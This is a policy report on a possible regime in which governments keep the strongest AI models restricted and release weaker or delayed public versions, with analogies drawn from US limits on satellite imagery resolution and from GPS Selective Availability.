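# Classified frontier AI models with weaker, delayed public versions

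## What a two-tier regime for AI models would consist of

In a two-tier regime for artificial intelligence, a government keeps the most capable AI models for itself and for users it approves, while companies may sell everyone else only weaker models, or the same models later. No government has announced one, but there are precedents. For decades the United States kept better satellite images, satellite navigation and cryptography for its own agencies than it let the public have. In 2026 American officials began to delay the release of particular AI models because of how well those models could break into computers, which made a standing two-tier regime easier to imagine.

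In this report, the restricted model is the stronger one, open only to the government and those it approves. The public model is the weaker or later one that anyone may buy or use. The capability gap is how much more the restricted model can do than the public one, on a stated measure.

### Models, weights and classification

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. Companies make one by running vast amounts of text and other data through tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

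Most frontier AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers, where the models answer requests that customers send over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that this lets a company monitor how people use the model, cut off those who abuse it, repair its safeguards and withdraw it altogether. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, loses these powers over every copy. A government that wants to hold a model back therefore has to act before the weights are released.

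Classification is a government's formal ruling that releasing certain information would damage national security. Once an American official has made that ruling, staff may store and discuss the information only on approved networks and in approved rooms, and anyone who passes it to an unauthorised person risks prosecution. To see it, a person needs a clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a job that requires that particular information. People without access may never learn that the information exists. For an AI model, this could matter as much as restricting access to the weights, because if the test scores are secret too, the public cannot tell how much more capable the classified model is than the public one.

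Ordinary American classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a model that a company trained with its own money normally falls outside it. Nuclear weapons are the exception. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that the Atomic Energy Act restricts weapons design information even when someone works it out without any classified source. In 1979 the government used the act to win a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though the underlying science was already public.

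Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect trouble in court because a secrecy order on research would restrain speech before publication. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A contract is probably a simpler way to keep a model secret, since a model that a company builds for an agency can come under government control without any new law.

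### The four working parts

Whatever its legal basis, the regime needs a threshold, a measured level of capability above which a model is restricted. Setting one requires choosing an ability that worries the government, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, a test for that ability, and a cutoff score. Toh and Jain describe three kinds of indicator. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but tracks ability only loosely. General benchmarks track it more closely, although models can score well because they have already seen the questions. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are the most expensive and the most informative, and Toh and Jain would use them to decide who gets access to frontier systems.

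Someone must also decide who may use the restricted model. Each additional user makes the model more useful but adds a place it could leak from. Access could be limited to a single intelligence agency, or extended to the armed forces and their contractors, allied governments, or the banks and power companies that would have to defend themselves against attackers with similar tools.

A two-tier regime also needs a way to make the public model weaker. The company can keep selling an older model, train a smaller one, or sell the new one with some abilities blocked. These options give the public very different products.

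The last part is a rule for when the restriction ends. The rule might set a date or require periodic review. It might also depend on foreign availability, meaning whether people can already get the restricted capability from sources outside the government's control. If a rival country sells an equally strong model, restricting the domestic one protects little. Without an ending rule, a restriction lasts until an official is willing to make the effort to lift it and take the blame for doing so.

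### Lag, cap, degradation and withholding

Suppose a company sells a model that finds 30 of 100 flaws planted in a test program. In January 2027 it finishes a new model that finds 80, and in January 2028 another that finds 95. The government gets each new model immediately, and the rule determines what the public gets.

| Rule | Public score, January 2027 | Public score, January 2028 | The new models' other abilities |
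|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag of one year | 30 | 80 | All of them, a year late |
| Fixed cap of 50 | At most 50 | At most 50 | Depends on how the company stays under the cap |
| Degradation | 30, with flaw-finding blocked | 30, with flaw-finding blocked | Nearly all of them, at once |
| Withholding | 30 | 30 | None |

A release lag is the time between a capability first existing and the public being allowed to use it. The lag is set in months, so the gap in ability depends on how fast models improve. Here the public trails by 50 points in the first January and by 15 in the second, because the later model improved less on this test. Faster progress would have widened the gap under the same rule.

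Under a fixed cap, by contrast, the public may have any model that scores up to 50, however good the restricted model becomes. The gap therefore grows from 30 points to 45 in a year and keeps growing as long as the frontier advances. The cap is in effect a threshold that officials never raise, and it doesn't specify how the company should stay below it.

Degradation gives the public the same underlying system with part of its performance blocked or made worse. A hospital or a translator loses almost nothing. But a user who gets past the block has a model that scores 80, so the real gap between the tiers depends on how strong the block is. Withholding avoids this problem because the public does not have the stronger system in any form, but it also denies the hospital whatever the new model could have done for medicine.

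The four can be combined. Withholding a model until a set date is a release lag, and a company could meet a cap by degrading its best model or by selling a weaker one.

### Three things it resembles

Companies already hold models back voluntarily. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, sharing it with selected partners first. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, under the name Project Glasswing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the Mythos release as consolidating a practice that dates back to GPT-2. These releases resemble a two-tier regime, but the company chooses who gets access and can end the restriction at any time, and a competitor with an equally strong model has no duty to restrict it.

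Under a licensing system, which Mark and Scher call approval regulation, the government decides only whether a model may be released. A developer must show that its model is safe before selling it, much as aircraft and drug makers must. Once the model passes, it is available to every customer, and the government gets no better version than anyone else. The two regimes can be hard to distinguish in practice. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026. This was close to licensing, but it would have been a two-tier regime if officials had kept using the full model while refusing to let the public have it.

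A two-tier regime assumes that the strongest model exists and that somebody is using it. A ban on building would instead prevent the strongest models from existing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a ban. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Toh and Jain add a ban to their access rules by setting a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any terms of access.

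### Who has proposed or predicted it

The best-known forecast is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture rather than being nationalised outright. The Pentagon would deal with the venture roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and work under heavy vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave.

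Two tiers follow from this, although Aschenbrenner gives them little space. The government would keep military uses for good. Civilian uses would come later, once "the initial peril has passed", as civilian reactors followed the bomb and the Boeing 707 airliner followed the company's jet bombers. In a footnote he adds that models a couple of years behind could still be released as open source. He specifies who would have access and roughly how long releases would lag, but he gives no measured threshold and does not define when the initial peril will have passed. He calls his main claim descriptive, though he also argues that no other option is sane. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of 21 May 2026, found that the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions, though some of his dates had not yet arrived.

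*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different regime. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The nonproliferation part of their strategy aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of the strongest models, and seek an international agreement that nobody release the weights of models above a set capability, such as that of an expert virologist. Models would refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, but researchers with a legitimate need could use the blocked abilities after an identity check.

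This implies two tiers of access, or degradation with exemptions in the terms above. However, the tiers separate vetted from unvetted users, so a university virologist with no link to the state is in the upper tier. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that traditional licensing suits a technology that changes so fast, and would rather make developers partly liable for serious misuse.

They disagree with Aschenbrenner about whether secrecy can work against a rival great power. He argues that Chinese intelligence will steal the weights unless the state takes over security, and treats that as almost sufficient reason for a government project. They think security that strong is implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and a clearance regime would drive Chinese researchers abroad. By their account, Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American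 AI companies. They also expect that a secret national project would invite sabotage from rivals who feared what it might produce. They consider public release the greater danger, since they think terrorists are more likely than governments to make a bioweapon. If they are right, a regime could still keep the strongest models from most of the public, but not from China.

*Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, a short forum post from the spring of 2026, is the plainest but least developed statement of the two-tier idea. It responded to a newspaper report that the White House was considering vetting models before release. The post argues that a government would not tolerate private companies having more hacking power than its own National Security Agency (NSA). It predicts that any AI above some level of general intelligence would go to a separate tier, perhaps through partnerships that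 amounted to a kind of nationalisation. It doesn't specify the threshold or who would have access, and its writer offers it as amateur thoughts.

Toh and Jain recommend three formal tiers. Anyone could use a deliberately limited system for learning, registered users could have stronger ones for research and business, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. But public bodies such as national AI safety institutes would administer the tiers on published criteria, which is nearly the opposite of classification. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises researchers who want an enforced delay between closed models and open-weight ones. That delay differs from a two-tier regime because the public could still buy access to the strongest models through company servers.

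None of these writers, then, sets out the whole scheme with all four parts. Aschenbrenner comes nearest in substance, and he was mostly forecasting.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The American government has classified the test for frontier models, but no public record shows that it has classified a model. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence.

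The review rules that go with the test are unpublished, which is not quite the same as classified. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the White House had discussed them with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cited reports that the rules apply to closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities. The rules were still not public on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) listed which models they cover among the things outsiders did not know.

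Other policy from the same month points away from two tiers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the order, directed defence and intelligence agencies to speed up their purchasing and close the gap between the models the public has and the weaker ones their own staff can use. According to RUSI, the Commerce Department used an export control directive on 12 June to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then suspended access for all its customers, but the directive did not classify either model.

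The public record is weak evidence here, because a classified model would be unlikely to appear in it. The memorandum allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own where security requires it, and it provides for a classified annex. In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute warned of a loophole for finished models that a company uses only internally and does not disclose, and argued that developers should have to disclose these to the government too. In such a case, the public would not have access to the strongest model, and the government might not either.

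## Where the line is drawn and when it moves: limits on satellite imagery

Satellite imagery is the clearest case of a government stating its threshold as a number. From the 1990s, the United States limited how sharp the images sold by American companies could be, while its own reconnaissance satellites took sharper ones. Officials changed the limit several times, usually because foreign sellers were offering equally good images or were about to.

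### What the number measures

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. The more pixels cover an object, the easier it is to recognise. A family car is about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and a person is about half a metre across the shoulders.

| Resolution | Pixels on the car | Pixels across the shoulders | What a viewer can make out |
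|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | About 8 | Half of one | Buildings, ships and large aircraft. The car is a smudge. |
| 50 cm | About 32 | 1 | A car as opposed to a lorry |
| 25 cm | About 130 | 2 | The type of vehicle, and a crowd but not the people in it |
| 10 cm | About 810 | 5 | Parts of a vehicle or a launch tower, and a person as a shape without a face |

L3Harris (2023), which makes satellite cameras, similarly says that 30-centimetre pictures show the types and colours of vehicles, but show a single person only if that person casts a distinctive shadow.

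Satellite images with a resolution near 10 centimetres rarely reach the public. One did on 30 August 2019, when President Trump released a photograph of an Iranian rocket launch site. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* attributes it to an American reconnaissance satellite launched in 2011, and outside analysts put its resolution at roughly 10 centimetres. At the time, American companies could not sell images sharper than 25 centimetres. Commercial satellites have since come close to 10 centimetres when photographing other spacecraft. *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit* describes a 12-centimetre image that the company Vantor took from 241 kilometres away in December 2025, which showed that a damaged satellite was largely intact.

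The sharpness of satellite images is easy to regulate because a regulator can estimate it from the satellite's blueprints. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is roughly 1.22 times the wavelength of the light, times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. Green light has a wavelength of about half a millionth of a metre, so a satellite 500 kilometres up with a 1-metre mirror can separate details about 30 centimetres apart. To reach 10 centimetres from the same height, it would need a 3-metre mirror. After launch, the operator can sharpen the images a little by flying the satellite lower but can't fit a bigger mirror.

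### From one metre to 25 centimetres

In 1992, Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which let the Commerce Department license private imaging satellites. The department issues the licences through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). No private imaging satellites existed when the Act passed, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020).

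Russia was by then selling 2-metre pictures from its military satellites, and American companies wanted to compete. In March 1994 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 23, in which he told agencies to look favourably on any system whose performance was already, or would soon be, available on the world market. American policy thus took foreign availability into account before any American company had a high-resolution satellite in orbit. Under the directive, the government could still interrupt collection or sales in a crisis, a power the industry calls shutter control. Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take 1-metre pictures, reached orbit in September 1999.

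At the end of 2000 the government approved half-metre licences, again with foreign competitors in mind. Companies had to wait 24 hours after taking their sharpest pictures before delivering them to customers. The delay made the pictures much less useful for finding troops on the move, but it did not hide runways or factories.

The half-metre limit also created two tiers of imagery from a single satellite. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, took pictures at a resolution of 41 centimetres. The American government received them at full resolution, while the company reduced everyone else's copies to 50 centimetres. This was degradation, as defined in the previous section, and the company could undo it without changing the satellite.

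In June 2014 the Commerce Department began allowing companies to sell satellite images with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. DigitalGlobe had requested the change, with the support of the intelligence agencies. It was about to launch a satellite with a resolution of 31 centimetres, and European competitors already sold half-metre images. DigitalGlobe could not sell its best images until the new satellite had been operating for six months. The new limit hardly affected ordinary cameras, because the best commercial resolution was still 30 centimetres in 2023, according to L3Harris.

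### Foreign availability becomes the test

The limits still hurt American companies in radar imaging. A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. As late as 2020, NOAA limited American radar companies to a resolution of 50 centimetres, while some foreign competitors were selling 24-centimetre images.

American companies had also lost their near-monopoly. In 2006, when NOAA last rewrote its regulations, it had issued 25 licences and knew of about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 it estimated that more than 250 further foreign systems had begun operating or were planned, and that more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. NOAA thought its limits had largely protected national security when American companies were often the only source of imagery, but it conceded that strict rules had arguably driven some operators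 to set up overseas.

NOAA's first attempt at reform, in 2019, would have kept fixed numbers, using a list of technical criteria to sort satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. Companies replied that the criteria were so conservative that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. NOAA considered loosening the numbers but decided against it, because it would have had to keep rewriting the regulation as foreign satellites improved. Also, if NOAA only matched foreign competitors, for example by allowing 24-centimetre imagery once a foreign company had reached that resolution, American companies could catch up but never lead, and a foreign company could always win customers by offering slightly sharper images.

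The final rule, published in May 2020, dropped the risk categories and instead sorts each satellite by who else already sells substantially the same data. The Space Review called the rule a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

| Tier | Who else sells such data | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside American licensing, usually a foreign company | Little beyond what statute demands, and no duty to obey shutter-control orders |
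| 2 | Only other American licensees | Obedience to shutter-control orders, and consent before photographing another satellite in detail |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 duties, plus temporary conditions if the Defense or State Department wants them |

NOAA can enforce a shutter-control order effectively in Tier 2 because every seller is subject to it. In Tier 1, a customer who was refused imagery would buy it from a foreign seller.

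NOAA counts data as available when someone other than a government can "readily and consistently" obtain them, so a picture that only a foreign spy agency can take doesn't count. It treats data as substantially the same when one product is a market substitute for another, which depends on sharpness, how often the satellite passes over, which colours it records and what restrictions a foreign government imposes. NOAA assigns tiers by what a satellite can do, so a company whose satellite can take 1-metre pictures gets the 1-metre tier even if it promises to sell only 5-metre ones.

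A satellite moves to a looser tier when a foreign competitor appears, and it stays in that tier even if the competitor later goes out of business. NOAA also gave up the power to add conditions after issuing a licence, and it cannot refuse a licence on the basis of what a satellite can see. The Defense and State departments may contest a tier, but only through an official of at least assistant secretary rank.

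The temporary conditions in Tier 3 are the closest the rule comes to restricting a capability. The Defense or State Department has 21 days to propose them. Each condition must address a specific and compelling risk, cover only data that no other source supplies, and be used only when no less restrictive measure would work. It expires within a year after the government obtains images good enough to judge the satellite, though NOAA can extend it up to twice, by a year each time. It can continue past three years only if the Secretary of Defense or State personally requests it.

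The delay is meant to give the government time to change its own behaviour, for instance by hiding what the new satellites would expose. NOAA expected foreign companies to acquire the same abilities eventually, and preferred that the government adapt while only American-licensed satellites had them.

The first set of conditions expired on 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect. NOAA removed 39 of them, including all current conditions on X-band radar, a common type of radar, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. It also reduced the area where certain kinds of imaging were forbidden to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. A few conditions remained at the Defense Secretary's request, and the Secretary must justify them again every year.

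The radar limits ended because they had an expiry date. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the Pentagon had insisted on them in 2020 because it feared that sharp images would reveal secrets about military bases. The limits applied to buyers other than the American government, so for three years the government could receive sharper radar pictures than anyone else. SpaceNews reports that once the limits ended, Umbra, an American radar company, could offer everyone 16-centimetre images instead of 25-centimetre ones. *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (Jewett, 2026) describes a new Finnish radar satellite designed for pictures sharper than Umbra's.

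### The limit on pictures of Israel

The US resolution cap on satellite images of Israel has never had an expiry date. In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which lets American agencies license such images only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. The government set the limit at 2 metres in 1998 and kept it there for 22 years. No such limit protects American territory, as the analyst Matt Korda told NPR (2023).

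The amendment is a relative test, so the figure should have fallen as foreign satellites improved, but someone had to check the market first. NOAA (2018) did so and found that pictures of Israel sharper than 2 metres were not readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from abroad. That wording came from NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006). Archaeologists who relied on satellite images had been campaigning against the limit, and Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, welcomed the result of the next review.

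That review is the most detailed public example of a foreign availability test. Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries operating cameras sharper than 2 metres. NOAA then approached 16 satellite operators and resellers as a customer might. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. NOAA obtained 12 sample images and had the resolution of each measured twice. The measurements were within 10 centimetres of the advertised resolutions, and the sharpest image had a resolution of 40 centimetres.

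In July 2020 the Department of Commerce (2020) moved the resolution limit for satellite imagery of Israel from 2 metres to 40 centimetres in one step. A 40-centimetre image has 25 times as many pixels for the same ground. The department knew of a few foreign sources that could produce sharper images or soon would, but it did not consider those images readily available, and it invited the public to submit evidence that they were. The new limit was still in force in October 2023, according to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*, after NOAA had lifted most of its other restrictions.

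Decisions like this depend heavily on the standard of proof. In 2020 NOAA accepted five confirmed sellers out of 16 as enough, but a stricter reviewer might have asked for more. The old limit also had a gap, because resellers in the United States needed no imaging licence and could legally sell foreign images of Israel that were too sharp for American satellite operators to sell.

### Buying or requesting a blackout

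Governments can also restrict pictures without changing a threshold. In 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, the American government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's pictures of the country. It paid more than $1.9 million, according to KeepTrack. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite taking 1-metre pictures, so one contract covered the whole market and the government didn't need a shutter-control order.

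After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, delayed its pictures of the region, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days (The American Bazaar, 2026). On 4 April it began withholding them indefinitely. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet was complying with a government request, which it said had gone to all satellite imagery providers. The hold covered pictures taken since 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Vantor, another imagery provider, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own controls.

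Under the 2020 rule, NOAA cannot order a Tier 1 operator to stop taking images, but any official may ask it to. Because the government is these companies' main customer, the voluntary request had much of the force of an order, yet it did not have to pass the tests that a licence condition would have.

The hold lasted for months and changed over that time. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. By November the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* opinion video. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes that pictures of Gaza and southern Lebanon help people assess harm to civilians.

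Officials feared that Iran would use commercial pictures to aim at American forces. There is little evidence that the hold prevented this. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, although that does not prove they would have ignored them. In September SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Iran was using Russian images. On 2 December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide pictures of the same places. The House Intelligence Committee had meanwhile asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

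The hold also did not keep the damage to American bases secret. The *Washington Post* found that Iranian attacks had damaged at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). Reporters worked from 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against independent images from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite programme. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres wide, but its images were detailed enough to confirm what the sharper ones showed.

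Kelevitch also describes Gulf governments looking for satellite images that Washington could not block. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, which have been fully operational since June. It built them with Iceye, a Finnish company whose exports fall under European controls. By July, European authorities had shown that they would delay images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American protest. American diplomacy can therefore affect a foreign source that is outside American licensing, and a foreign availability test has to take this into account.

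### Absolute and relative thresholds

NOAA's tiers are relative thresholds because what they restrict depends on what others sell, unlike an absolute threshold such as 25 centimetres. An absolute threshold can still end up following the market, as happened with American export controls on computers.

In the 1990s the government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 exporters needed a licence to sell a machine rated above 7,000 to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000, about 27 times as high. The limit was a fixed number, but in practice it rose with the market, because ordinary business servers kept catching up with it. Buyers could also wire many permitted machines together into something faster. Increases were slow because a 1997 law required the president to give Congress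 six months' notice of each one, which Congress later cut to 60 days.

US export policy for advanced chips was designed to keep the country a couple of generations ahead of rivals such as China, so it could allow older chips to be exported as newer ones appeared. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" and said it was no longer good enough, and that the country should keep as large a lead as it could. The export controls of October 2022 set fixed performance limits with no schedule for raising them. Like the fixed cap in the earlier example, these limits leave the buyer further behind every year.

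NOAA gives up a restriction when foreigners catch up, because by then it mostly hurts American sellers. Sullivan wanted chip restrictions to stop foreigners from catching up at all, which can work only while they cannot make comparable chips themselves. Foreign availability therefore still determines how long the restrictions are useful.

### What an AI threshold would need

Suppose officials applied NOAA's test to AI. An American company has a model that scores 80 on the flaw-finding test from the earlier example, and the best model that anyone can buy or download abroad scores 60. The company could freely sell a model that scores 60, which would leave a capability gap of 20 points. When a foreign model reached 80, the restriction would end. The gap could never be larger than the American lead over what foreigners sell, and the release lag would last about as long as foreign developers took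 to catch up. A government that wanted a bigger gap would have to set an absolute threshold and accept that its own citizens would eventually have weaker models than a foreign company's customers.

Either version needs a measure on which the developer and the official can agree. Training computation is the closest AI equivalent to image resolution in centimetres, since a developer can calculate it in advance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a threshold for reporting to the government. But computation tracks ability only loosely, much as the speed of a single computer was a poor guide to what a room full of them could do. A test score tracks ability better but is less stable. The same model may score higher if the tester gives it more time, better tools or better instructions, and people keep finding such improvements after release. Because nobody may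 have seen a model's best performance yet, NOAA's principle of judging a system by what it can do is harder to apply to AI than to a mirror in orbit.

The foreign availability test would work better for AI models. Officials could buy access to foreign models, or download those with open weights, and run the same tests on them. This might be easier than the Israel review, where NOAA had to persuade 16 sellers to answer. But officials would still have to decide what counts as a substitute. A foreign model might match the American one at finding flaws but cost ten times as much to run, or refuse most requests until a skilled user bypassed its safeguards. NOAA's definition would also ignore a strong model that only a foreign intelligence agency could use. That makes sense if the restriction is meant to keep the ability from criminals, but much less sense if it is meant to keep the US ahead of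 that agency.

Evidence from outsiders would be harder to use for AI models than for satellite imagery. NOAA's unclassified sheet *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) sets out foreign benchmarks, so a company can see what it has to match, and the Commerce Department invited anyone to challenge the limit on imagery of Israel. A company could not show that a foreign model had passed a classified benchmark, such as the one under Executive Order 14409, because it would not know what the benchmark was.

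A review date matters at least as much as the numerical limit. NOAA's radar conditions ended on time because officials had to act to keep them. The 2-metre limit on imagery of Israel stayed in force until officials acted to change it, which took 22 years. The three-year maximum would be far too long for AI, since companies release several generations of models in that time. It would be better for AI restrictions to lapse after a few months unless a cabinet secretary personally renewed them. The grounds for renewal could be much the same as in the 2020 rule, including whether the government can reduce the risk in some other way.

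Limits on satellite imagery differ from limits on AI models in several ways. Sharpness is a single number, yet NOAA still ended up weighing many other features. A general-purpose model has thousands of abilities, and limiting one may hold back the rest. Imaging restrictions can also be limited to one region. Planet could withhold pictures of the Gulf and keep selling pictures of Brazil, whereas a company that withholds a model withholds it for every purpose.

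Satellites are also few and hard to hide. NOAA had 73 active licences in 2020, and anyone with a telescope can track a satellite. Hobbyists quickly identified the one that took the 2019 photograph. An official can therefore make a reasonably complete list of foreign competitors and buy a sample from each. Nobody can make such a list of the models that companies and governments run on their own servers, so a foreign availability test for AI would cover only the models their owners chose to reveal.

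## How the public version is made weaker: degraded GPS and blocked AI answers

For most of the 1990s, under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon deliberately degraded the signal that every Global Positioning System (GPS) satellite gave civilians. Approved users could remove the errors. This degradation was on a far larger scale than that of GeoEye-1's reduced-resolution images, and civilian engineers soon learned to undo it. Whether users can do the same to a weakened AI model depends on how its developer weakens it.

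### How a receiver finds its position

A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 kilometres up and continuously broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that took 70 milliseconds has travelled 21,000 kilometres. Three such distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect. Because the clock is cheap, the receiver uses a fourth satellite to solve for the clock's error along with its three coordinates. A timing error of a ten-millionth of a second makes a distance wrong by 30 metres.

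The receiver measures the travel time using a code, a fixed pattern of ones and zeros that each satellite transmits on a schedule. It generates its own copy and shifts it in time until the two match, and the size of the shift is the travel time. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) describes two such codes. The civilian C/A code repeats every millisecond and has only about a thousand possible alignments, so a receiver can try them all in a fraction of a second. The military P code repeats every seven days and has roughly 6 trillion, so the receiver needs an approximate starting point in the sequence before it searches.

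### False clocks and false orbits

Selective Availability added two kinds of error. The first, called dither, made the satellite's clock signal wander. A clock error of 150 billionths of a second, for example, lengthens or shortens the measured distance to the satellite by 45 metres. The second, called epsilon, falsified the orbit data, so receivers calculated their position using the wrong location for the satellite. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing paper, the errors varied in a way that prevented users from quickly averaging them out.

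The errors followed a coded sequence. Military receivers contained a security module that could calculate the errors and subtract them completely, while everyone else had to use the signal with the errors in it.

Porteous and Kaplan put the resulting accuracy at 101.2 metres for civilians and 16.4 metres for the military. These figures probably come from different measures, because *The Global Positioning System*, a 1995 study by the US National Research Council, gives a smaller gap when it measures both services the same way.

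| Horizontal error | Civilian, with Selective Availability | Civilian, without it | Military specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% of readings fall within | 100 m | 30 m | 21 m |
| Half of readings fall within | 42 m | About 12.5 m | 8 m |

The capability gap was therefore about five to one, and the Pentagon had created nearly all of it by degrading the civilian signal. Without that degradation, the civilian signal was almost as accurate as the military one. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* records a circular error of only 2.8 metres in the first hours after the policy ended, which is even better than the table suggests.

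### The code that stayed secret

The Pentagon withheld the P code by encrypting it into what engineers call P(Y). Without the key, a receiver cannot generate a matching copy to line up with the signal. Makers of surveying equipment learned to take some measurements from P(Y) without the key, with a large loss of signal strength, but they never obtained the code. Porteous and Kaplan contrast this with Selective Availability, which outsiders defeated while the encryption was still working.

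Encryption protected the P(Y) code better than it protected the military's lead in accuracy. Civilians who corrected the degraded C/A signal could fix their positions more precisely than an ordinary military receiver could, so they had little reason to break P(Y). The military signal was still much harder to counterfeit, and it could tolerate roughly ten times as much jamming power (about 10 decibels more).

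### Subtracting the error

Selective Availability was easy to undo because two receivers near each other pick up almost the same deliberate errors. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. It calculates how far away each satellite should be, compares that with the distance it measures, and broadcasts the difference. A ship about 20 kilometres away can use these corrections to remove most of the error from its own measurements.

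| | Satellite A | Satellite B |
|---|---|---|
| Station's true distance | 20,200,000 m | 21,500,000 m |
| Distance the station measures | 20,200,045 m | 21,499,970 m |
| Correction it broadcasts | −45 m | +30 m |
| Distance the ship measures | 20,213,047 m | 21,488,971 m |
| Ship's distance after correction | 20,213,002 m | 21,489,001 m |
| Ship's true distance | 20,213,000 m | 21,489,000 m |

Differential GPS reduces the ship's errors from 47 and 29 metres to 2 and 1 metres. It does this without a key, and nobody has to discover how the Pentagon generated the false data.

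The National Research Council calculated that without the dither, a clock correction would stay accurate to within 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes. The dither made corrections outdated much sooner, so they had to be updated more often. Corrections also worked less well for receivers far from the reference station, because a false orbit causes a different error when the satellite is viewed from a different angle. Wide-area networks solved this by sending a separate orbit correction for each satellite.

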